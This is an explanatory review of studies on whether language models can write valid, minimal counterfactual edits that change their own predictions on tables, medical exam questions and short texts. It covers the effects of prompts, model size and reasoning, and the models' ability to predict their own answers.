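Mayne and colleagues asked each model for two edits of each row in their three tables. They had the model's answer for every row, so they could compare both edits with the nearest valid one. The unconstrained prompt asks the model to revise the data so that the model would have given the other answer, and doesn't mention the size of the edit. The minimal prompt asks for the smallest change that would do this, adds that the revision should "fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explains how to calculate Gower's distance. They made the two requests in separate continuations of the same conversation, so neither edit could influence the other.

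The seven models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, two open reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series (32B and 70B), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. The newest date from April 2025, so all seven are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Nearly all edits worked under the unconstrained prompt, but most failed under the minimal prompt. The table below gives averages over the seven models. Mayne and colleagues report the average validity for income, and the other averages are calculated from their results for individual models.

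| Task | Prompt | Validity | Excess distance of valid edits | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unconstrained | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Minimal | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Unconstrained | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Minimal | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Unconstrained | 98% | 0.36 | 0.09% |
| Heart disease | Minimal | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

Across all models and tasks, exact match averaged 2.9% under the unconstrained prompt and 14.9% under the minimal prompt. The highest was 31.5%, for Gemma on income. A clinician who asked one of these models what would change its heart disease prediction would nearly always get a true statement about the model. If the clinician asked for the smallest such change, the answer would be false almost three-quarters of the time.

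Under the unconstrained prompt, all of o3's edits were valid, but they were larger than necessary. The mean excess distance on income was 0.16, equivalent to about 26 unnecessary years of age. On house prices it was 0.42, equivalent to moving the area across its whole range, from 500 to 10,000 sq ft, and adding two bathrooms, beyond the change that was needed. On heart disease it was 0.50, equivalent to changing the patient's sex and moving their blood pressure from one end of its range to the other. Under the minimal prompt, the mean excess distance fell to about 0.02 on all three tasks, but validity fell to 50% on income, 40% on house prices and 32% on heart disease.

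Chance can't explain the near-perfect validity under the unconstrained prompt. Suppose a model answers "above" for a share p of the table and proposes rows from it at random. A random edit would be valid with probability 1 − p if the original answer was "above", and with probability p if it was "below". The average over the table is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. So the models must have been able to predict well which kinds of input get which answer, but not precisely where the answer changes.

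Under the minimal prompt, validity varied much more between models, and the best model differed by task. On income, validity ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-R1 70B to 67% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. On house prices, o3 was best with 40%, while Claude scored only 18%. On heart disease, DeepSeek-R1 32B was best with 34%. No model combined high validity with small edits on any task. Under the unconstrained prompt, excess distances were smallest on income, and Mayne and colleagues suggest this may be because the income table has only two features instead of four.

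### Where the edits land

When o3 had to raise the predicted price of a house, it proposed the largest house in the table 46% of the time, one with 10,000 sq ft, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A random choice among the table's 1,600 houses would pick this one less than 0.1% of the time. For heart disease, 34% of o3's edits set every feature to its highest or lowest value in the table.

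Such an edit flips almost any answer. Suppose that making a house bigger in any respect never changes the model's answer from "above" to "below". The largest house is at least as big as every other house in every respect, so if the model answers "above" for even one house, it must also answer "above" for the largest. Anyone who knows that bigger houses tend to cost more could propose this edit without knowing the model's decision boundary.

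The edit also hardly depends on the house it is meant to explain. The model proposes the same edit for a house it prices just under $1,500,000 as for one it prices far below that, although 500 more square feet might have been enough to bring the first house up to $1,500,000.

The income table has no such safe extreme. A 96-year-old with a doctorate has the highest possible age and education but may well be retired, so a model could reasonably predict an income below $50,000. Mayne and colleagues suggest that irregular relationships like this are why the models didn't go to the extremes on income. The models instead proposed typical high earners. To raise a predicted income, Llama 3.3 70B often proposed someone between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree.

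The paper illustrates both prompts with a 65-year-old whose education ended at 6th grade and whose income the model predicts is below $50,000. The unconstrained edit changes the age to 35 and the education to a bachelor's degree. This edit is valid, but its Gower's distance is 0.45, almost half the largest distance possible in the table, and it doesn't show whether both changes were needed. The minimal edit changes only the age, to 55. Its distance is 0.06, but it is invalid because the model still predicts an income below $50,000.

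Edits under the minimal prompt typically fail because they are too small. Mayne and colleagues plotted the edits that Llama and o3 proposed for every row of the income table, and many stop short of the boundary where the model's answer would change. More of o3's edits than Llama's lie close to the boundary, so o3 did better than taking an equally short step from every starting point.

The low validity also suggests that most of the errors come from edits that don't go far enough. If a model's edits were equally likely to overshoot the boundary or fall short of it, about half would be valid. On income, Gemma, GPT-4.1 and o3 were close to this, at 50% to 52%, and Claude was above it. But on the other two tasks, every model was below half, and most were far below. This reasoning is only approximate, because an edit to several features can also fail by changing the wrong ones.

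### Why the valid small edits look so accurate

In the house price table, o3's valid edits had a mean excess distance of 0.02, only slightly more than the 0.013 distance of the smallest possible change, 500 sq ft. But this average leaves out the invalid edits, and Mayne and colleagues point out that the valid ones mostly started close to the boundary, where there was little room to overshoot.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model answers "above" for houses of 5,500 sq ft or more and "below" for smaller ones. If only the area can change, the minimal counterfactual is 5,000 sq ft for each of the ten houses from 5,500 to 10,000 sq ft, in steps of 500. Now suppose the edits come from a rule that uses no information about the boundary and reduces every house's area by the same amount.

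| Cut (sq ft) | Validity | Excess distance of valid edits | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.007 | 10% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 0.026 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 0.059 | 10% |

Larger cuts raise both validity and excess distance, so excess distance is lowest where the rule fails most often. The real models show the same trade-off. Here it arises only because the rule does not take into account where the boundary is, so a larger cut is the only way to make success more likely. Exact match stays at 10% for every cut size because each cut is exactly right for one house. It would vary somewhat with real tables, whose rows are not spaced so evenly around the boundary.

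This distortion is clear in the real results for house prices under the minimal prompt. There, 40% of o3's edits were valid and 24% were exactly minimal, compared with only 10% and 7% of Llama's. Yet Llama looks slightly better on mean excess distance, with 0.010 to o3's 0.015.

A minimal counterfactual is always valid, so dividing exact match by validity gives the share of valid edits that were exactly minimal. For o3 on house prices, that share is 23.9/40.3, or about 59%. The next table gives each model's validity under the minimal prompt, with this share in brackets.

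| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 50% (63%) | 15% (67%) | 32% (50%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% (58%) | 10% (71%) | 25% (43%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 11% (37%) | 13% (91%) | 34% (56%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 10% (41%) | 21% (62%) | 25% (68%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67% (31%) | 18% (52%) | 23% (43%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% (60%) | 19% (58%) | 19% (54%) |
| o3 | 50% (53%) | 40% (59%) | 32% (55%) |

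In 16 of the 21 combinations of model and task, more than half the valid edits could not have been any smaller. This does not show that the models edit precisely, since the rule that cuts every house by 500 sq ft would score 100% on this measure. DeepSeek-R1 32B came closest to that pattern on house prices, where only 13% of its edits were valid but nine in ten of those were exactly minimal. On income, Claude had the highest validity of any model but the lowest share of exactly minimal edits, as one would expect from larger edits.

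Mayne and colleagues don't report how well a fixed small step would do on the real tables, though they have the data to calculate it. If always making the smallest possible change in the right direction gave an exact match rate of, say, 10% on house prices, then o3's 24% would be evidence of some knowledge of its boundary, and Llama's 7% would not. They could also use the same data to measure the selection effect directly, by checking how validity depends on the distance from the original row to the boundary.

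Exact match was higher under the minimal prompt than under the unconstrained one in 19 of the 21 combinations, so asking for a small edit usually helps models find the smallest one. The exceptions were the two DeepSeek models on income. With the 70B model, switching from the unconstrained prompt to the minimal one lowered exact match from 19.7% to 4.2% and validity from 93% to 10%.

### Other wordings, temperatures and distances

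The wording of the prompts does not seem to explain the trade-off. Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 20 versions of each prompt and tested them all on Llama 3.3 70B with the house price table. The results varied only slightly, and no version led to edits that were both valid and minimal.

However, these versions were all very similar. For the unconstrained prompt, o3 could change the verbs, the tone and the layout, but it had to keep the order of the instructions and avoid any mention of size. The check therefore shows that the exact phrasing hardly matters, at least for this model and task. It doesn't show what would happen with a request between the two extremes, such as one for a fairly small change that the model is confident would work. Judging by the invented rule, validity and excess distance might both end up somewhere in the middle while exact match hardly improved.

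The researchers also repeated the experiment at temperature 1.0, which makes the models choose their words more randomly. For the six models other than o3, average validity under the minimal prompt went from 34% to 32% on income, from 16% to 17% on house prices and from 26% to 28% on heart disease. A few individual results moved more. Gemma's validity on income fell from 50% to 37% under the minimal prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 32B's on house prices fell from 92% to 78% under the unconstrained one. Neither change affects the overall pattern.

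With the three other distance measures, Llama's validity under the minimal prompt was only 12% to 13%. The excess distances of the valid small edits ranged from 0.0001 to 0.128, but this range is weak evidence about the edits. The measure that gave 0.0001 adds up squared differences, and squaring shrinks small overshoots much more than large ones. The measure based on sentence embeddings gave 0.128, perhaps because embeddings don't reflect the sizes of numbers very closely.

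The apparent mix-up between house prices and income makes this check less informative. It appears in both the September 2025 version and the one Mayne and colleagues published in the conference proceedings that November. They say they chose house prices because the two prompts differed most there. If the data are really from the income table, the check covers only the simplest of the three tasks, and nobody has shown that the choice of distance matters as little with four features.

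An edit can be both valid and minimal. If a model gives both answers somewhere in a table, every row has a minimal counterfactual. The trade-off arises because the models don't propose that counterfactual. It may be possible to reduce this trade-off. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, trained four open models to prefer the better of their own edits when editing short texts. Validity rose by 12.55% in relative terms, and the edits stayed as close to the originals as before.

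### Small edits to medical exam questions

A later experiment found similar failures in longer texts. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 questions from a dataset based on the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers several answers. After a model answered, the researchers chose one of the other options and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered the rewritten question.

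Only 228 of the 900 edits (25%) counted as valid. To count, an edit had to be plausible and limited in scope as well as change the answer, so this figure is not directly comparable with the similar average of 27% for heart disease under the minimal prompt. Among the 672 failures, 57% left the answer unchanged and 26% changed more of the case than necessary. In most of the rest, the model restated the target answer without changing any clinical facts. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues describe the excessive edits as having changed the answer, so about 45% of all edits would have counted as valid if changing the answer were the only requirement.

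The models made both kinds of error under a single prompt, but edits that did too little were more than twice as common as edits that did too much. The experiment included no unconstrained prompt, so it can't show whether the same models would have done better with larger edits. The evidence is also weaker than the results from the tables, because nobody knew the minimal counterfactual for any question. Language models judged whether the edits were plausible, and no clinician checked them. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, made 837 of the 900 judgements.

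An edit can also leave the answer unchanged because it alters the wrong thing. One question described a 24-year-old man with a bowel disease and asked which finding was most specific to the disease. GPT-4o mini changed the man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same. In the house price table, a larger change in the same direction can often fix an edit that falls short. That was not possible here, because the patient's sex had no bearing on the answer.

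MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, had the highest share of valid edits at 63%, compared with 25% for the next best model. One of its valid edits was to a question about the dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a patient weighing 50 kg. The dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and the target was 3,000 units. MedGemma changed the weight to 100 kg, which gives 3,000. It could have found this edit by solving the equation for the weight, without knowing anything about how it would respond, as long as it also calculated the dose correctly when given the edited question.

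## Model size and edits to ordinary text

Larger models are generally better than smaller ones at arithmetic and at rewriting text, so an edit like MedGemma's, which requires some arithmetic but no self-knowledge, should succeed more often as models grow. Kalyvas and colleagues measured the effect of size across ten open models, four from Meta's Llama 3 family and six from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The smallest has 1 billion parameters (1B) and the largest 72 billion.

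The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and answered yes or no to whether a statement follows from a short passage. The researchers requested edits in three ways. The baseline prompt gives the label the text received and requests "minimal changes" that would produce the opposite one. The history prompt makes the same request in the conversation that contains the model's first answer. The rationale-first prompt has the model list the words that caused the label, then allows it to change only a minimal set of them. Each model then classified its edited texts from scratch.

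The table gives the results for the baseline prompt. Closeness is the score based on edit distance, where 1 means an unchanged text.

| Model | Reviews: validity | Reviews: closeness | Entailment: validity | Entailment: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 0.50 | 22% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 0.75 | 21% | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 0.70 | 65% | 0.76 |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 0.88 | 87% | 0.78 |
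| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 0.61 | 53% | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 0.80 | 55% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 0.73 | 80% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 0.81 | 84% | 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 0.74 | 95% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 0.78 | 94% | 0.77 |

Kalyvas and colleagues fitted a regression to all 60 combinations of model, task and prompt. Each doubling of model size was associated with 11.9 percentage points more validity (95% interval 9.2 to 14.7), after controlling for task, model family and prompt. Closeness rose by only 0.014 per doubling. Similarity of meaning, measured with sentence embeddings, rose by 0.010, and its interval includes zero. So the larger models did not achieve their higher validity by making larger edits.

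The interval looks more precise than the evidence justifies, because the 60 values come from only ten models, two families and two datasets. Kalyvas and colleagues call the analysis descriptive. The two smaller Llama models also belong to release 3.2 and the two larger ones to release 3.1, so they differ in more than size.

### Most of the gain comes early

Most of the improvement comes before models reach 8B parameters, so a constant gain per doubling in size describes the results poorly. The next table shows validity averaged over the three prompts.

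| Task and family | Smallest (1B or 1.5B) | Middle (7B or 8B) | Largest (70B or 72B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Llama | 4% | 90% | 89% |
| Reviews, Qwen | 12% | 74% | 87% |
| Entailment, Llama | 20% | 63% | 88% |
| Entailment, Qwen | 51% | 84% | 94% |

On film reviews, Llama reaches its full gain from model size by 8B. With the baseline prompt alone, validity is 80% at 8B and 82% at 70B. The film-review percentages are all consistent with a test set of 199 reviews, so the difference would be five reviews. Llama improves more gradually on entailment, but almost two-thirds of the gain still comes by 8B.

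The largest models are about nine or ten times the size of the middle ones, which is more than three doublings. Averaged over both tasks, both families and all three prompts, their validity is about 12 points higher, roughly the gain the regression attributes to one doubling. Some flattening is inevitable because validity cannot exceed 100%. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore also modelled the odds (the ratio of valid to invalid edits) and found that they roughly double with each doubling of size. This analysis allows for the 100% limit, but starting from the 8B result, it still predicts 97% validity for Llama 70B on film reviews.

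At the other end of the scale, Llama 1B changed about half the wording of the film reviews but flipped its own answer for only six of them. Its edits may have left the sentiment unchanged, or its answers may hardly depend on the review. If a model calls every review positive, for example, no edit can change its answer. Larger models may therefore score higher partly because they classify better, rather than because they edit better. Kalyvas and colleagues don't report how accurately each model classified the original texts or how often it gave each label, which would help to separate these explanations.

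The two tasks also differ most for the weakest Qwen model, which scored 17% on reviews and 53% on entailment. This may be because almost any change to the people or actions in a passage will stop a statement from following, whereas a review usually contains many signs of its author's opinion. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues had earlier found the opposite order of difficulty in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024), where models flipped the original label more easily in sentiment analysis than in entailment or hate speech. They also found that the models wrote fluent edits but struggled to keep the changes minimal.

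### Whether larger models edit the right words

Kalyvas and colleagues also checked which words the models changed. Both datasets come with passages that people marked as evidence for the correct label. The researchers calculated what share of the replacements, insertions and deletions in each edit fell inside the marked passages.

Suppose people marked "dull", "predictable" and "failed" in "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". An edit that replaced only those three words would score 1. A looser edit, "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", makes seven changes, only three of them to marked words, so it would score 0.43.

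This score rises by 3.2 points with each doubling of model size. On film reviews, averaged over the prompts, it rises from 0.33 for the smallest Llama model to 0.50 for the largest, and from 0.30 to 0.59 for Qwen. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions.

The result is too weak to establish that conclusion, because the score compares a model's edits with the words people consider important, not the words that influence the model. A larger model that had only become better at imitating human readers would also change more of the words people marked, and it would flip its own answers more often because it classifies reviews much as people do. To show that a model had found the evidence behind its own decisions, the researchers would need to check which words it edits in inputs where it relies on different words from people.

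### Studies that found less effect of size

The results table in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' February 2025 preprint gives little support to their statement that smaller models did better. The table covers a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six datasets. The larger model has the higher validity in 12 of the 18 comparisons, the smaller one in 5, and they tie in 1.

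These figures don't establish the opposite claim either. If size made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about one time in seven. One of the 12, Gemma 27B's lead over Gemma 9B on the census questions, is also very weak evidence, because the smaller model produced almost no edits there. In the abstract of the version they published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues list model size among the things they varied but make no claim about the direction of its effect.

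Mayne and colleagues tested stronger models on their tables and were surprised to find "no clear relationship" between a model's general ability and its performance. For example, under the minimal prompt, o3 has the highest exact match averaged over the three tables, at 22.5%, but Gemma 2 27B is second at 19.1%, even though it is the smallest of the four models whose size is public. GPT-4.1 scores 17.5%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 13.4% and Llama 3.3 70B 9.0%. The 32B and 70B versions of DeepSeek-R1 score almost the same, at 11.5% and 11.6%.

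Much of the disagreement disappears when one compares models of similar size. Kalyvas and colleagues found their largest gains below 8B. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested little in that range, since their smallest model has 7 billion parameters, and Mayne and colleagues started at 27B. In the Qwen family, which has two models above that size, validity was on average one point lower at 72B than at 32B across the two tasks and three prompts. The results on text therefore also show no benefit of size in the range where Mayne and colleagues found none, though this comparison covers only two models.

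The studies also used different measures. Closeness, unlike excess distance and exact match, doesn't depend on what the nearest valid edit is. If the larger models were better at finding the minimal counterfactual, their closeness would probably have risen more than it did. But it might have stayed level despite that improvement if their answers took more words to change.

This difference in measurement may also explain why Qwen 72B flipped 94% of its answers when prompted for "minimal changes" to text, while most edits failed under the minimal prompt for tables. A small edit to a table moves a value slightly along a scale, such as by 500 square feet. In a text, replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only one word but turns criticism into praise. A model can therefore keep nearly all the words of a review and still move it far beyond the boundary. The text prompt was also less demanding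 than the table prompt, since it specified only that the changes be few and defined no distance.

All these results concern older models. Kalyvas and colleagues published theirs in September 2026, but the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models they tested date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the best models of late 2026. Testing such models on film reviews would probably reveal little, because the best result there was already 96.5%, from Llama 8B with the history prompt. Exact match scores on the tables are still low enough for a large improvement to show.

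### Asking for the decisive words first

If validity and minimality trade off in text as well, an instruction that makes edits smaller should also make more of them fail. Asking a model to name the decisive words before it edits them tests this, because it directs the model to a few words.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to edit the descriptions in DiscrimEval, which call for yes-or-no decisions about people. Given a plain request, the model changed 30% of the text, and 90% of its edits were valid. When it first had to identify the reasons for its decision, it changed only 11% of the text, and 47% of its edits were valid. The study tested seven models on six datasets, and in 30 of the 42 combinations, a smaller share of edits was valid when the model identified its reasons first.

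Averaged over all models and both tasks, validity was 65% with the history prompt, 63% with the rationale-first prompt, which asks for the decisive words first, and 62% with the baseline prompt. Kalyvas and colleagues write that the rationale-first prompt lowers validity, which is true in comparison with the history prompt. Compared with the baseline, it raised validity in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in 9. Excluding four changes smaller than one percentage point, it raised validity in 9 combinations and lowered it in 7.

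Whether the rationale-first prompt raises or lowers validity depends partly on model size. Among models of up to 8B parameters, validity rose in 9 of 12 cases, perhaps because weak models benefit from having the task split into two steps. For every Qwen model of 14B and up, it fell on both tasks. The table shows the results for the five largest models, with the baseline prompt first and the rationale-first prompt second.

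| Model | Reviews: validity | Reviews: closeness | Entailment: validity | Entailment: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 80% → 93% | 0.70 → 0.86 | 65% → 64% | 0.76 → 0.80 |
| Llama 70B | 82% → 89% | 0.88 → 0.92 | 87% → 87% | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| Qwen 14B | 81% → 74% | 0.81 → 0.82 | 84% → 84% | 0.75 → 0.80 |
| Qwen 32B | 92% → 82% | 0.74 → 0.90 | 95% → 90% | 0.73 → 0.77 |
| Qwen 72B | 94% → 83% | 0.78 → 0.89 | 94% → 92% | 0.77 → 0.78 |

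The three large Qwen models follow the pattern from the tables. On film reviews, Qwen 72B kept more of the original wording and flipped fewer of its answers. In 14 of the 20 combinations, closeness and validity moved in opposite directions. In all nine cases where validity fell, the edits became closer to the original.

In the other six combinations, both measures improved. Llama 8B's edits to film reviews became much closer to the originals, but their validity still rose by 13 points. With the baseline prompt, this model had apparently been changing many words that had little influence on its answer, so it could leave them alone without losing validity. Llama 70B also improved on both measures. The trade-off in text is therefore a tendency with clear exceptions. It is also much milder than in the tables. The large Qwen models lost an average of 6 points of validity across the two text tasks,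 while validity for income dropped by more than 60 points between the two prompts.

Where there is a drop, these experiments can't show exactly what causes it. The rationale-first prompt that Kalyvas and colleagues used tells the model to name the decisive words and then change only those. If the list leaves out an important word, the edit may fail even though the model could have written a valid one without the restriction. A prompt that asked for the list but then allowed any edit would separate the effect of naming the words from the effect of the restriction.

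The drop may be much larger on DiscrimEval because a decision about a person, unlike the verdict on a film review, can depend on several facts together. Changing the fact that seems most important may not be enough to change the decision.

### Edits that change the correct answer

In their editing prompts, Kalyvas and colleagues never told the model that it was explaining its own decision. For film reviews, they asked for changes "so that the classifier would predict" the other label, without saying that the model was this classifier. For entailment, they asked the model to change the passage so that the statement no longer followed from it, which is a request to change the correct answer rather than a classifier's prediction.

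A model can satisfy either request by writing a text whose correct label is the target and then classifying that text correctly. Let e be the share of edits that make the target the correct label, and c the share of edited texts that the model classifies correctly. If there are two labels and the two kinds of error are independent, then

validity = e × c + (1 − e) × (1 − c)

The second term covers cases in which the edit fails to change the correct label but the model misclassifies the edited text. If e and c are both 80%, validity is 68%. If both are 97%, validity is 94%, the same as Qwen 72B's result on film reviews. Validity could therefore rise sharply with model size just because larger models write and read better, even if their self-knowledge doesn't improve.

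This calculation shows what is possible, but some evidence suggests that it isn't a complete explanation. When people relabelled Llama 3 70B's edited reviews for Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, their labels reversed far less often than the model's did, so an edit may change a model's answer without changing the answer that people consider correct. Kalyvas and colleagues didn't have anyone relabel the edited texts, so the size of e is unknown for their models.

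An edit of this kind can be particularly informative, as a sample exchange printed with the prompts shows. The passage is "An animal is running outside", and the statement is "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field". The model answers that the statement follows from the passage, which is wrong, since the animal could be a horse. The sample edit replaces "animal" with "cat", and the answer changes to no. The correct answer is no both times, so a change in the correct answer can't explain the flip. The flip suggests that the model mistakes a statement that could be true for one that must be true, which a user would want to know.

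The wording of the request makes such discoveries harder, because it is least suitable for the wrong answers that most need explaining. When a model has wrongly said that a passage entails a statement, the request asks for a passage that does not entail it, and the original already meets that condition. A model that noticed this could return the passage unchanged, and the test would count the edit as a failure if the model then repeated its first mistake.

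Dehghanighobadi and colleagues avoided part of this problem. Their prompt for film reviews asks for a changed sentiment, but their prompts for the other datasets ask for an edit that changes "your answer". This makes the aim clear, but the model can still achieve it with an edit that changes the correct answer, which is the obvious way to get a different result from an arithmetic problem. The wording also doesn't necessarily affect what a model does, as Madsen and colleagues found when they switched between "you" and "a human".

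The choice of inputs probably matters more. A model can predict its own answer to an enthusiastic rewrite of a film review by imitating human opinion. But nobody can tell from a house's floor area and three counts of rooms and floors whether it costs slightly more or slightly less than $1,500,000. Near that boundary there is no shared opinion to imitate, so a model has to predict its own answer some other way. That may be why size helped so much with rewriting reviews, while the more capable models had no clear advantage in finding the smallest change to a house's details that would change their answer.

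## Reasoning, and why the edits miss

A model could try to work out in writing where its boundary lies, instead of guessing. It could list several edited versions of a house, predict its own answer to each, measure each one's distance from the original, and choose the nearest one that it expects to change the answer. Reasoning models should be good at this because companies train them to reason at length in writing before they answer. Three of the seven models that Mayne and colleagues tested on their tables were reasoning models, and two of those three can be paired with similar models that answer directly.

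DeepSeek made R1 70B by training Llama 3.3 70B further on worked solutions from its much larger R1 model, so the two 70B models are the same size and share most of their training. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 are less closely matched. The versions in the study date from the same week of April 2025, but OpenAI has not published how the two models are related. The table shows the results under the minimal prompt, with the reasoning model second in each pair.

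| Task | Llama → R1 70B: validity | Llama → R1 70B: exact match | GPT-4.1 → o3: validity | GPT-4.1 → o3: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15% → 10% | 8.8% → 4.2% | 52% → 50% | 31.1% → 26.2% |
| House prices | 10% → 21% | 7.3% → 13.2% | 19% → 40% | 11.2% → 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 25% → 25% | 10.9% → 17.3% | 19% → 32% | 10.3% → 17.5% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't appear to help. That holds for income, where both reasoning models with partners did slightly worse than those partners, and the two DeepSeek models had the lowest exact match of all seven. The conclusion seems too harsh for the other two tables. On house prices, both reasoning models with partners flipped their answers about twice as often as their partners did. On both tables with four features, the three reasoning models had the three highest exact match scores. Reasoning was still far from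 a solution, as o3 failed on 60% of the houses.

Temperature doesn't explain the differences. When the other models ran at o3's temperature of 1, o3 still led GPT-4.1 by 40% to 20% on house prices and R1 70B still led Llama by 20% to 9%.

Different boundaries might explain these results. Each model has its own boundary between answers, and small edits succeed more often when many rows of the table lie close to it. DeepSeek's extra training changed R1 70B's answers about houses as well as how it reaches them, so R1 70B's boundary may have been easier to cross. A cleaner comparison would use one model with reasoning switched on and off. Claude Sonnet 3.7 allows this, but the researchers tested it only with reasoning off.

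The pairs also gave different results with the unconstrained prompt. R1 70B made smaller edits than Llama on income and house prices, and more of its edits failed. On house prices, 78% of its edits were valid, compared with 100% of Llama's. o3 overshot the boundary by more than GPT-4.1 did on all three tables.

Results on ordinary text give no sign of a large benefit either. In the fresh-context tests by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 32B's validity on film reviews was 92%, just under the median. No model's validity exceeded 13% on arithmetic, even though arithmetic ought to suit a reasoning model better, since it can write a problem whose correct answer is the target and then solve it.

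Reasoning has a similarly small effect in newer models on a related task. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models explain their answers in prose and measured how much the explanations helped other models predict the explainer's answers to similar inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations were slightly more helpful when it used high reasoning than when it used none. For GPT-5.2, the differences between reasoning settings were within the margin of error.

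To learn why the edits to the tables miss, Mayne and colleagues considered three things a model needs to find the nearest valid edit. Its answers must be consistent enough to form a boundary, it must be able to compare distances, and it must be able to predict its own answer to a given input, which is called self-prediction.

### Is the boundary stable?

If a model's answers varied from one session to the next, a good edit could fail by chance. Mayne and colleagues tested this by having o3 write 50 versions of the income question. The versions had different introductions and sometimes reversed the order of the two possible answers, but all asked the same thing. Llama 3.3 70B then answered them at temperature 1.0, which the researchers chose to increase the variation.

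Llama's answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that had failed in the main experiment, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings, while the other 8.6% would have worked under at least one. Counting all of that 8.6% as valid would raise Llama's validity on income under the minimal prompt only from 15% to about 22%.

The check covers one model and the simplest of the three tables. Instability could matter more for a model like o3, because more of its edits land close to the boundary, where answers vary most. Instability can hardly explain Llama's failures, because most of those edits stop well short of the boundary.

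### Can the models compare distances?

For the second condition, each model received a house, four other houses chosen at random, and the definition of Gower's distance, and had to pick the nearest of the four. Over 1,000 trials, o3 was always right, DeepSeek-R1 70B was right 99.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 32B 98.7%. The models that answer directly did much worse. GPT-4.1 and Llama were right 72% of the time, Claude 71% and Gemma 58%. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

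The gap is unsurprising, because the prompt allowed models to reply only with the letter of the chosen house. A model without a reasoning stage had to compare 16 feature values and average the results without writing anything down. The requests for edits were similarly restrictive, allowing only the edited values in the reply. The comparison is therefore between models that wrote out long working and models that wrote none.

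Poor arithmetic can't explain why most small edits fail, though, because an edit's validity doesn't depend on distance. A model that knew its own answers but miscalculated distances would propose edits that worked but were larger than necessary. The scores support this. DeepSeek-R1 32B was nearly perfect at comparing distances but found the minimal counterfactual for only 3.9% of the income table, while Gemma, the worst at comparing distances, found it for 31.5%, the best result of any model.

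Skill at calculating distances may still have helped the reasoning models on the tables with four features, though nobody has tested this explanation. A model that doesn't calculate them may not detect that removing a bathroom is a much larger change than removing 500 sq ft. The income table has only two features, so there is less to calculate.

### Do the models predict their own answers?

That leaves self-prediction. Mayne and colleagues think a model might have perfect knowledge of its boundary, or it might consider candidates one by one and correctly predict its answer to each. They expected to see signs of either in the model's reasoning trace, and they read 30 randomly chosen traces in which DeepSeek-R1 70B edited houses.

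The model did not explicitly try to predict its own answer in any of the 30. It took into account that the edit should be small, listed several candidates and calculated their distances correctly. But it often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model that it could not examine.

One printed trace shows the model's reasoning for its edit to the 8,000 sq ft house used earlier to illustrate Gower's distance. The paper introduces the trace as an attempt at a minimal edit, but the prompt printed with it is the unconstrained one. The reasoning starts from the premise that larger homes tend to cost more. The model considered reducing the area to 500 sq ft, but chose 2,000 because 500 might be too extreme. It kept the single bedroom and cut the four bathrooms and three floors to two each, because more of either usually means a higher price. It concluded that such a modest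 house should cost less than $1,500,000.

The whole argument is about houses, and it would read the same if the task were to predict an estate agent's answer. The reasoning includes no check of whether the smaller area alone would have been enough to change the model's answer, which would have made the other two cuts unnecessary. Reasoning this way can easily produce an edit that works but is much too large.

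Thirty traces from one model and one table are weak evidence. A sample of 30 could contain no attempts even if up to about a tenth of all traces had one. o3 produced valid small edits for houses almost twice as often as R1 70B and may reason differently, but OpenAI doesn't release its full reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how far written reasoning reflects the process that produces an answer. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this but consider traces informative enough to be useful. The disagreement is especially relevant to the first of their two routes, in which a model simply has knowledge of its boundary. Such a model would have no need to write about the boundary, so its absence from the trace would not be evidence against this route, though the high failure rate is.

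### Telling the model to simulate itself

Perhaps R1 70B could predict its own answers but didn't realise that the task called for it. Mayne and colleagues therefore added a six-step procedure to the minimal prompt for houses:

1. Propose an edit.
2. Imagine receiving the edited house in a new session, and predict the answer.
3. Check whether that answer differs from the original one.
4. If it does, try an edit closer to the original. If it doesn't, try one farther away.
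5. Repeat this for at least five edits.
6. Choose the nearest edit that should work.

The prompt also told the model to simulate its own decision-making and warned it that an independent instance of itself would judge the result.

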